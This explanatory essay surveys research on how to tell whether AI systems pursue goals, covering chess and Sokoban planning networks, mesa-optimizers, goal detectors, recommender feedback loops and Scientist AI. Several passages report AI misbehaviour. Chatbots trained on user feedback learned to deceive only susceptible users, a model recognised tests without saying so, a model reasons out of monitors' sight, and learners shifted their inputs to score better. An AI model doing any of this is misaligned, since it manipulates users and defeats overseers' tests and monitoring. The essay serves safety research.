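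They then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked it up in about 67% of runs.

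The hypothesis that the system is trying to reach the goal square predicts most of these moves, but not its attraction to the key. An inspector could explain that attraction by adding a second goal, such as collecting keys, or a rule, such as "move toward objects that are usually useful". The results do not show which is correct.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits a modelling framework, not a property of the system itself. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with many agents.

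*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in pursuit of that goal, and that each of these four conditions depends on a choice by the observer. The paper calls the set of choices a reference frame. For example, an observer could draw a learning system's boundary around its whole neural network and random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. Whether a frozen policy adapts depends on whether the observer counts a change in its output as adaptation.

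The third condition needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction, to rule out trivial goals. The paper leaves open which principles are defensible.

A test can be useful even if its result is relative in this way. A car's speed is relative to a reference frame, but the police can enforce a speed limit because everyone measures speed relative to the road. As with the bank's check on its trading program, the answer is a matter of fact once the inspector has fixed the goals, the rival rules and the outcomes that count. Dennett similarly considers beliefs perfectly objective, even though one can detect them only by adopting the intentional stance and seeing how well it works.

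The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have exact formulas for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has anything like that for agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* does not yet define a frame mathematically. Two inspectors who disagree about a trading program may therefore have no way to reconcile their results, and a company that wants its program judged harmless could look for a frame that gives that verdict. Choosing the frame before the test would prevent such a search, and trying several reasonable frames would show whether the verdict depends on the choice. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using the measures as practical tools, as long as people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

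No choice of frame, however, can separate two goals that predict the same behaviour. In training, Filan's controller would score equally highly for maximizing reward and for maximizing the measure it actually pursues. So prediction can flag a frozen controller that the adaptation test misses, but it cannot identify the controller's goal. The two goals predict different behaviour only where the reward and the measure disagree, and the inspector may not know which situations those are. A system that knew it was being tested could also deliberately behave well in the situations the inspector tried.

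## Can looking inside a frozen network settle the question?

Two goals that produce the same behaviour in every test may still involve different computations inside the system. Filan wanted a criterion that someone could check from an algorithm's internal details, and the definition by Hubinger and colleagues comes close. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function that the system explicitly represents.

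Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap fails, however well it holds water, because it runs no algorithm. A word filter runs one that checks a list for matches, but it fails because it never compares possible outputs. Most networks that label images fail too, because although training has made their errors rare, the networks themselves generally don't search.

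The definition also provides a name for Filan's worry. A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that score well. If the network it produces also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. It might end up searching for doors or for red things. These objectives lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object. Someone who could read the mesa-objective would know which one the agent had without building such a maze.

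### A goal that nobody can point to

Hubinger and colleagues' main natural example of a mesa-optimizer is humans, whom they contrast with plants, which only carry out rules of thumb that evolution selected. But nobody has found anything in a human brain like the line of code that scores a position in a hand-written chess program. If an objective must be a separate, readable score to count as "explicitly represented", their definition of an optimizer may exclude humans, the clearest optimizers we know.

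Animal research gives this objection some support. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brains seemed to track progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. A trained network could work similarly, in which case an inspector looking for a stored goal would find nothing. A thermostat is the opposite case, because its dial stores a target but it doesn't compare alternatives.

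Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately concerned about a system that pushes the world toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that internal search is enough reason to expect this, but add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Computing an answer or replaying one

Some AI safety researchers distinguish two ways of producing good answers. In direct optimization, the system compares options after it receives a question. In amortized optimization, most of the computation happens during training, and the finished system only applies what it learned. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large cost over the years in which it benefits.

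An extreme case of the amortised kind is a table that lists a winning move for every chess position with only a few pieces left. A computer could build it by working backward from checkmate. Once built, the table is as fixed as a list of banned words. A player that follows it still reaches checkmate from any listed position, even if someone shifts a piece along the way, so the player passes Flint's recovery test. The player fails the search-based definition because all the searching happened when the table was built.

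This difference matters for safety because a direct optimizer can produce an answer to a situation that nobody considered, whereas the table has no answer for a position its makers left out. More computing time also tends to improve a direct optimizer's answers but doesn't change the table's.

Like a lookup table, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, turns each position into a move in a single pass. It learned to predict which moves a separate search program would explore most, so its parameters are in effect a compressed record of earlier searches. But the network cannot literally be a table, because it has only 109 million parameters and chess has more than $10^{40}$ legal positions. It must compute something that carries over to new positions. That could be a large collection of rules of thumb, such as "attack two pieces at once", or it could include looking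 ahead.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela's network with the search program removed. The network alone still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It keeps separate activations (the numbers computed between input and output) for each square of the board, so the researchers could examine what it stores at a particular square.

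The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To find out, they replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position, such as one with an extra piece. They picked alterations that changed the strong network's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss them. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations at the landing square of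 the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The squares involved in the first move or the alteration also had large effects, as expected. Among the remaining squares, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

A second experiment tested how this information travels. One number in the twelfth layer controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same component to zero had a much smaller effect.

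Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts something from a network's activations. It identified the third move with 92% accuracy. A probe on a copy of the network with random parameters reached only 15%, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. Probes alone would show only that the information is present, but together with the first two experiments, this result is good evidence that the network uses it.

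Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found evidence that the network can look ahead to the fifth and seventh moves and along more than one line. The seventh move seems to be near the network's limit, and the results varied a lot with the type of puzzle.

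None of this identifies the network's goal. A commentator trying to predict a grandmaster's next move has to look ahead, just as a player trying to win does. The network was trained to predict the search program's choices, so the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found fits both "win the game" and "predict the stronger player."

### Solutions found and then dropped

Even a working look-ahead may not determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each layer's activations in the same network through the final output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 hard puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the network played a different one. All three signs of look-ahead were also present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker.

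Most of the dropped solutions (87.3%) involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The network also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that estimate was more favorable after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play. They measured how each layer's preferred moves affected qualities such as king safety, and found that the late layers shifted toward caution. They then adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that the opponent's threats counted for less. This recovered 71.7% of the dropped solutions, far more than adjustments in random directions would explain. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

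The researchers also ran the search program on these puzzles to check whether the network had played safe only because it was faithfully predicting what the program would do. The program gave an average of 93.1% of its attention to the correct move, so the network fell short both as a player and as a predictor of the program. "Look-ahead plus some cautious habits" therefore describes the network better than either goal does.

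An inspector who finds the look-ahead might wrongly assume that the network will always play a checkmate it has found. Watching the network miss simple checkmates could lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that it cannot look ahead. Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether a search exists, but a safety team also needs to know when the search controls the output.

### Plans for pushing boxes

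Networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban provide more direct evidence of planning. The player pushes boxes around a grid and onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game from reward alone, without a built-in model of what its moves do. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

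To look for plans, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe had just 160 parameters and read only the activations for that square. These probes did far better than probes that made the same predictions from the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network started with a promising route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first proved impossible. By editing these representations, the researchers could make the agent form and carry out plans they had chosen.

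In a closely related network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plans without probes. The network's memory consists of channels, each of which holds one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They call the channels that hold such routes path channels, and they tested them by erasing their memory at each step while still letting them respond to the current board:

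| Channels erased | Fall in the share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The control in the middle row shows that the larger fall did not come merely from erasing more channels. In a separate test on 10,000 moves, editing the channels for box movements produced a chosen alternative move 86.3% of the time.

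Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of the method. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. An obstacle puts negative numbers into a path channel, and these spread back along the path and erase its last steps, so another route can emerge. If two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The researchers used this understanding to make the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. A network trained on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 puzzle.

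The parameters of these networks stay the same while a plan forms, fails and changes. The networks also perform better with more computation before they act. Feeding such a network the opening position ten times before its first move raised its solve rate by 4.7%, whereas a word filter gains nothing from processing the same message ten times.

It is less clear whether they meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The network represents where the targets are and builds its plans from there, but it chooses between conflicting paths by activation strength, which may not count as scoring plans on an explicit objective. A definition that excluded a network that forms, revises and carries out plans would probably be too strict.

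The experiments also don't establish which goal the network pursues. Taufeeque and colleagues' network received the board as coloured pixels, so it could be pushing boxes onto targets or onto anything of a certain colour, like the agent trained on red doors. Researchers could test this by recolouring the targets and checking where the network's plans begin.

### What success at many goals implies

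The networks had to learn what their moves would do before they could plan. *General agents contain world models* (Jonathan Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals. Roughly, if such an agent does nearly as well as possible at goals that take many steps, an observer can work out how its environment responds to actions by giving it goals and watching its choices. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, is fully observable and has fixed rules.

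The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Take the mouse on the icy floor, which keeps its footing with probability 0.75. Suppose the mouse could earn a reward in either of two ways: by keeping its footing at most $k$ times in 100 steps, or by doing so more than $k$ times. If the two goals begin with different moves, its first move shows which one it has chosen. A capable mouse picks the likelier goal, so for small $k$ it chooses "more than $k$", and for large $k$ it chooses "at most $k$". The switch happens at the median number of successes, $m$. For $n$ steps with success probability $p$, the median is always within one of $np$, so

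$$\left|\frac{m}{n} - p\right| < \frac{1}{n}$$

With 100 steps, the experimenter can estimate how slippery the floor is to within one percentage point, without asking the mouse about it directly. The estimate is less accurate for an agent that sometimes chooses badly, but longer goals improve it.

The theorem does not cover an agent that pursues only immediate results, which may do well without a model of the world. It also does not apply directly to a chess network that accepts no new goals. A system can also model the world without having a goal, as a weather simulation does. An inspector who sees a system succeed at many long tasks can therefore conclude that it is more than a simple filter, but not which outcomes it would pursue if nobody gave it a task.

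### Training a detector for goals

Instead of looking for a particular algorithm, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier on examples. They generated some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward and finding a policy that did well on it. For a given policy $\pi$, their measure compares how likely each method was to produce it:

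$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random})} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's probability that the policy came from a reward. The second step follows from Bayes' theorem if the examples contain equal numbers of both kinds. If $p = 0.9$, the measure is 9.

In 10,000 small artificial environments with ten states each, the most useful clue for telling policies made for a reward from random ones was whether a policy stayed in its current state. Policies made for a reward tended to stay put less and to keep more states within reach. These signs suit goals that require change better than goals that require keeping things as they are. An AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in its present position might look random to a classifier that relies on them.

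Xu and Rivera then turned from policies to the activations of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained versions of it on mathematics problems, taking the training signal either from every token (a word or part of a word) or from a single random token in each text. The single-token version was meant to resemble an agent whose rewards are rare, which has to think further ahead. A classifier told the versions apart, even on a different set of problems, and placed models trained on ten tokens in between. The classifier detected how the researchers had trained each model. This relates to goals only by analogy, because learning from one random token per text does not in itself give a model a goal.

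Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any probe of this kind can work in general. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and so can different parts of one system, so a detector trained on some examples may miss the rest. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Classifiers trained to tell from the raw parameters which task each network had learned did no better than chance.

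That warning is fair when comparing the raw parameters of separately trained networks. In many networks, one can reorder the internal units without changing what the network computes, so two networks that compute the same function can have quite different parameters. The warning applies less to activations. Probes in the chess and Sokoban experiments successfully read future moves from activations, and they only had to work on the network they were trained on.

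Their other doubt is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse could be searching for cheese while representing only "something yellow". But this may be a reason for a safety team to look inside, since such a mouse may well run to a lemon, and the team would want to know that beforehand.

### Language models

The methods that worked on board games depend on advantages that language models lack. A chess network has separate activations for the square h4, and researchers can compare those activations with a puzzle's known best line. When a language model is asked to buy a plane ticket, nobody knows in advance what the plan should look like or where the model would store it.

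A newer approach translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes a set of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the first copy to include it. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

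The team used this method to audit Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so in its output, and other methods supported this reading. Detecting such unstated beliefs helps when auditing systems that behave well only when they recognise a test. In a separate benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, automated auditors with the tool did better than those without it. However, a belief about being tested is not a goal, and the benchmark shows only that the tool can help find faults like those people plant.

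The need for such tools is growing. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and inspectors can read it for signs of a plan. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Finding no plan in the written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model has none.

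Two leading teams have stopped making a full understanding of neural networks their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team was also giving priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons included the growing share of reasoning that models leave unwritten, and the need to investigate misaligned behaviour in present models and catch it as it happens. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If such a monitor reports a hidden plan, an inspector can test that specific claim, for instance by editing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes.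 If it reports nothing, there may be no plan, or the monitor may have failed to put one into words.

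## How do the criteria sort filters, sandboxes and systems that learn from their effects?

Nobody can yet read a large language model's plans with confidence, but we can try the tests on machines so simple that nothing about them is hidden. Imagine a gate that controls which messages reach an office. A hundred messages arrive each day, the gate passes a share $t$ of them, and each passed message has a probability of 0.125 of going to a human reviewer. The office wants ten reviews a day. The expected number is

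$$100 \times t \times 0.125$$

so the right setting is $t = 0.8$. Three versions of the gate start there:

- Gate A keeps $t$ at 0.8 permanently.
- Gate B raises $t$ after a day with fewer than ten reviews and lowers it after a day with more.
- Gate C also aims at ten reviews, but it keeps a record of its past settings and the reviews that followed. From this record it estimates what changing $t$ does, and it sets $t$ accordingly.

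On ordinary days all three pass 80 messages and produce ten reviews, so nobody could tell them apart by watching.

Now suppose the probability of a review rises to 0.2. Gate A still passes 80 messages, which now lead to 16 reviews. Gates B and C both lower $t$ to 0.5, which brings the number of reviews back to ten. If B changes $t$ by 0.02 for each review above or below ten, its daily settings are 0.80, 0.68, 0.61, 0.56 and so on toward 0.5.

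If $t$ again starts at 0.8 and the probability is 0.125, but reviewers now look at blocked messages instead of passed ones, the expected number of reviews is $100 \times (1-t) \times 0.125$. Gate A blocks 20 messages, which gives 2.5 reviews. Gate B raises $t$, as it does after any shortfall, but this leaves fewer blocked messages to review, so the shortfall grows. After two adjustments, B passes everything and there are no reviews. Gate C's record shows that raising $t$ now reduces reviews, so it lowers $t$ to 0.2, which blocks 80 messages and restores ten reviews.

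| Gate | Ordinary days | Probability rises to 0.2 | Reviewers check blocked messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $t = 0.8$, 10 reviews | $t = 0.8$, 16 reviews | $t = 0.8$, 2.5 reviews |
| B | $t = 0.8$, 10 reviews | $t = 0.5$, 10 reviews | $t = 1$, 0 reviews |
| C | $t = 0.8$, 10 reviews | $t = 0.5$, 10 reviews | $t = 0.2$, 10 reviews |

These figures are averages, and real counts vary from day to day, so C can't learn much from a small change in $t$. Lowering $t$ from 0.8 to 0.75 would raise the expected number of reviews only from 2.5 to about 3.1, and C would need roughly seven weeks at each setting to distinguish that from chance. Lowering $t$ to 0.4 would raise the expected number to 7.5, and a few days might be enough. C could look no better than B if an inspector checks too early or if C tries changes that are too small.

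### Telling the gates apart

Overwriting $t$ separates A from B and C. If somebody sets $t$ to 0.3, it stays there in A, which then gives fewer than four reviews a day, but it returns to 0.8 in B and C. So only B and C meet Flint's definition of an optimizing system. The regulation criterion gives the same result, because B and C contain a part that counts reviews and resets the gate.

The adaptation test separates B from C, but B's result depends on what counts as its policy. Both changes altered what the gate's setting does, and B responded to the higher probability of a review. B passes if the policy is $t$, which it changed when its effects changed, but fails if the policy is the rule "raise $t$ when reviews fall short", which it never changes.

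To identify what an agent values, Kenton and colleagues count a response only if, among other checks, it stops when the choice no longer affects anything. Suppose someone disconnects the gate, so that 80 messages get through each day whatever the setting. If the probability of a review then rises to 0.2, there are 16 reviews a day, and B lowers $t$ every day until it reaches zero, even though this changes nothing. C would soon learn from its record that $t$ no longer matters, and would have no basis for moving it. B therefore fails the check, while C passes if it leaves $t$ alone when nothing depends on it.

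An inspector has to see what happens when reviewers switch to blocked messages to separate B from C by prediction. The description "It keeps reviews at ten" predicts both gates' behavior when only the probability changes, but after the switch it predicts only C's correctly. The rule "raise $t$ after a short day" predicts B's behavior throughout and is about as short as that description.

Internal search may not distinguish B from C. C could estimate that the number of reviews is $12.5(1-t)$, set this equal to ten and solve for $t$. Or it could go through the settings 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, predict the number of reviews for each, and choose the setting that comes closest to ten. Only the version that compares settings is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but both versions behave the same way, so the difference hardly matters for predicting what the gate will do next.

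### Six systems compared

The next table adds a word filter, a sandbox, a trained classifier and a planning agent, such as the program that has to buy a plane ticket. The columns cover six questions:

- Closure: do the system's parts rebuild one another?
- Regulation: does a dedicated part respond to disturbances by switching how the rest works?
- Recovery: does the system return to a few target states after interference?
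- Adaptation: would it change its policy if its actions had different effects and it could learn of this?
- Prediction: does a goal predict its behaviour better than a rule does?
- Internal search: does it compare possible outputs by a score?

| System | Closure | Regulation | Recovery | Adaptation | Prediction | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word filter | No | Borderline | No | No | Borderline | No |
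| Sandbox | No | Borderline | Only if it resets itself | No | Borderline | No |
| Frozen learned classifier | No | Borderline | No | No | Yes, for correct labels | Usually no |
| Gate B | No | Yes | Yes | No, by the stricter check | Borderline | No |
| Gate C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the program |
| Planning agent | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the news reaches it | Yes | Yes |

Closure gives the same answer for all six, so it is no help in sorting machines like these.

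The word filter is borderline for regulation. It has a detector with a specific trigger, which even a harmless message will set off if it quotes a banned word, but this affects only that message and not how the filter handles others. The filter is also borderline for prediction, because a description of its goal is no shorter than a description of its rule. A sandbox that checks each request against a list of permissions is borderline for the same reasons. A sandbox that just has no network connection has no detector and is as passive as a wall.

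Some sandboxes restore a clean copy of the system after every run. Such a sandbox passes the recovery test, since any file a program altered goes back to its original state. This is a false positive, because the sandbox copies a stored image over whatever is there and would keep doing so even if the copying started to cause damage.

The classifier gets its only "yes" from the method of Orseau and colleagues, because "it tries to label spam correctly" is far shorter than a mechanical description of a trained network. But this goal concerns only the classifier's own outputs, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* excludes such goals. With those goals excluded, the classifier looks much like the word filter.

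It is unclear whether the planning agent meets the regulation criterion because it may have no separate part in charge, and it can adapt only to changes it detects.

Gate C and the planning agent get almost the same answers on the six criteria, and C is an optimizer in the sense used here because it steers the number of reviews toward ten. Yet few people would worry about C, because it can only change one number, while the planning agent might write to the reviewers or reschedule their shifts. The criteria don't measure the range of actions open to a system, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls its affordances and treats separately from whether the system has a goal.

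### A frozen filter that goes back for retraining

The classifier's answers in the table apply only to the classifier by itself. Suppose the office uses it as the gate, and an engineer retrains it every Sunday on the week's reviews. Its parameters don't change from Monday to Saturday, so any test run during those days will show a fixed rule. Over several months, however, its decisions determine which messages people review, those reviews become its training data, and the training determines its next decisions. The classifier is then part of a loop that may steer toward something, even if the classifier by itself never does.

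Whether a retrained system takes its own effects into account depends on how the retraining works. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models whose predictions change what they predict. It distinguishes a stable model, which would stay the same if retrained on its own results, from an optimal one, which scores best once its effects are taken into account. These can be different models.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform shows videos with long predicted times more prominently, so people watch them longer. In simplified notation, let $q$ be the watch time due to the video's own quality, $f$ the current prediction, and $\beta$ the strength of the platform's influence. People then watch for $q + \beta f$ minutes on average, and retraining makes this the next prediction:

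$$f_{\text{next}} = q + \beta f$$

When $q = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the predictions approach 20 whether they start below or above it. A first prediction of 0 is followed by 10, 15 and 17.5, and a first prediction of 40 is followed by 30, 25 and 22.5. If $\beta$ is 1.5, the predictions grow without limit, but Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty on large predictions still makes them settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the stability result to a wide class of algorithms that update as data arrive.

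A loop that settles in this way passes the recovery test. In the example, it also doubles the watch time, from the 10 minutes that quality alone would produce to 20. But the training never scores a prediction by how long it makes people watch. Each round only fits a model to the data that resulted from using the previous one. The longer viewing is a by-product of accurate prediction, much as the Lenia patterns avoided blank regions only because they were regaining their shape. Like Gate B, the loop reacts to the results of its own actions without estimating what those actions do.

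Retraining can select for a model's effects on people. If a platform tries several versions of its model for a month and keeps the one with the longest watch times, it favours versions that make people watch longer. The model can be the same frozen network whether or not it was selected this way.

### Learners that shift their own users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is an early study of how a change in the training procedure can turn a by-product into something the loop selects for. It considers a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what people will click. The recommender can raise its score by getting better at predicting, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict, for example by driving away readers with varied tastes.

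One of their tests reduces this to two random numbers, each with an average of zero, which a learner has to predict. The honest answer is zero for both. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that other number, a prediction just above 0.5 costs about 0.25 in expected squared error and saves $\sigma^2$, so it pays in the long run whenever

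$$\sigma^2 > 0.25$$

Zero for both is the stable answer, because retraining will always return it, but it is not optimal if the variance is large enough.

Ordinary learning algorithms gave the honest answer. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners then often predicted more than 0.5, although they were scored the same way as before. Those whose earlier predictions had made their present task easier scored better, so the procedure copied them. Examining a single learner's algorithm would have revealed only a rule for reducing its current error.

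Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to count only the current reward, so they should always have defected, and with plain training they did. With population-based training, many learned to cooperate with their future selves. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed the test in three of five runs, without any outer selection. The agent's last move usually matched its current one, so cooperating appeared to go with higher rewards. Limiting what a learner counts as reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will ignore the later effects of its actions.

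The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing an article increases interest in similar ones, and satisfied readers return more often. The audience drifted with either training method because the researchers had built drift into the simulation. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate and the drift faster and larger, but only among learners whose accuracy was above 60%. Drift alone is therefore weak evidence that a recommender steers its users, and the increase in drift once the training procedure could reward it is better evidence.

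As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners among parallel copies of the environment, so that a learner that changed an audience did not get the easier predictions that resulted. Like disconnecting the gate from the messages, this cuts the link between an action and its benefit. It removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. A success suggests that the behaviour depended on the later benefit, but a failure is harder to interpret.

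Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, later analysed a randomized experiment on a real short-video service. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the service promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. In the group that received the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended.

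Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender's learning. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had little data on how much they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed more of these videos. The rise during the campaign week could simply mean that people enjoyed the reminders. Its persistence and the later changes in what the recommender showed are better evidence of learning, though the researchers infer the mechanism from these patterns.

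The recommender behaved more like gate C than gate B, because it revised its estimate of what an action does and changed its policy to match. The experiment also illustrates that a system can fail to adapt merely because it never tries the action in question. According to the researchers, the recommender discovered tastes that people already had, so the experiment does not show it reshaping its users to make them more predictable.

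The clearest evidence of steering by chatbots comes from experiments with simulated users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning to earn positive feedback such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An inspector who tested such a model on fifty randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance of including no susceptible ones, since $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$.

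People may be harder to influence than simulated users. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 participants discussed controversial topics with a chatbot or read fixed statements. Their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's answers moved noticeably toward theirs. Nobody was training the chatbot on the participants' approval, so this doesn't contradict Williams and Carroll. But it shows that when a person and a chatbot can influence each other, most of the change may be in the chatbot.

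A chatbot can also change its own inputs without learning anything. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users reword their prompts to get better answers and use a model less after they notice errors. As users adapt, even a frozen chatbot will receive different messages in its second month than in its first. Before concluding that a chatbot steers its users, an inspector should check whether anything in its training or memory responds to the change in messages.

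### Can a classifier have a preference?

Bengio and colleagues argue that whether a classifier only predicts or also has a goal depends on how it is trained. In their view, a classifier trained in the standard way, to give the highest possible probability to the labels in its data, is not goal-directed, but one trained with twice as much weight on one class has a preference.

The effect of the weight is easy to calculate. Suppose that a certain kind of message is spam with probability $q$, and the training counts spam $w$ times as heavily as other mail. The classifier's best answer is then

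$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With $w = 1$ this is $q$. With $w = 2$, a message that is spam 40% of the time gets a probability of about 57%. A filter that blocks anything above 50% would let the message through with $w = 1$ and block it with $w = 2$. Bengio and colleagues regard equal weights as a natural consequence of observing the world. Doubling one weight is an arbitrary choice in favour of one outcome, as when a chess program prefers winning to losing.

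The distinction is useful for designers, but it doesn't always correspond to a difference in the classifier. Suppose an engineer keeps the weights equal but puts every spam message into the training set twice. Ideally, training would produce the same probabilities as doubling the weight on spam. Yet the classifier with unequal weights would count as having a preference, while the one trained on duplicates would count as accurately describing an unusual collection of mail. A defender of the distinction could answer that the duplicates misrepresent the real mail, so the preference entered through the data. This seems right, but then nobody can find the preference by inspecting the classifier alone. They would also have to know how common spam is where the classifier is used.

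A preference in this sense is also much weaker than steering. A frozen classifier that overweights spam would get the same answers in the table as one that does not. It is like a kitchen scale that reads a little heavy but does nothing to change the weight of what is put on it. This is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' view that a dangerous agent needs affordances and intelligence as well as a goal, and that all three are matters of degree.

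They acknowledge that unweighted prediction has its own difficulty, because a forecast can make itself true. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a prediction that the bank is sound might keep them calm. Either prediction could turn out correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the system gives.

Bengio and colleagues' proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to answer questions without acquiring goals, and its design keeps it out of loops like the ones above. They would train it on a fixed set of data, toward an objective that does not depend on what happens in the world, and it would keep no memory between questions. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask for the probability of an event assuming nobody acts on the answer. Bengio and colleagues note that feeding its answers and new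 observations back into later questions could turn it into an agent. The same caution would apply to retraining it every week on the consequences of its own forecasts. The design is a research plan, and they say that unexpected ways for agency to emerge need more study.

### Keeping the fixed parts fixed

If learning from results can turn a filter into part of an optimizer, one response is to keep certain safeguards out of the learning. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes this for personal assistants that stay with someone all day and decide for themselves when to act. One gate controls which information the assistant may receive, and another controls which actions it may carry out. Neither gate learns, and both sit outside the learned system. In Ferreira's words, "the agency module must not be its own kill-switch". The assistant can adapt to its user, but only within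 limits that its learning cannot change.

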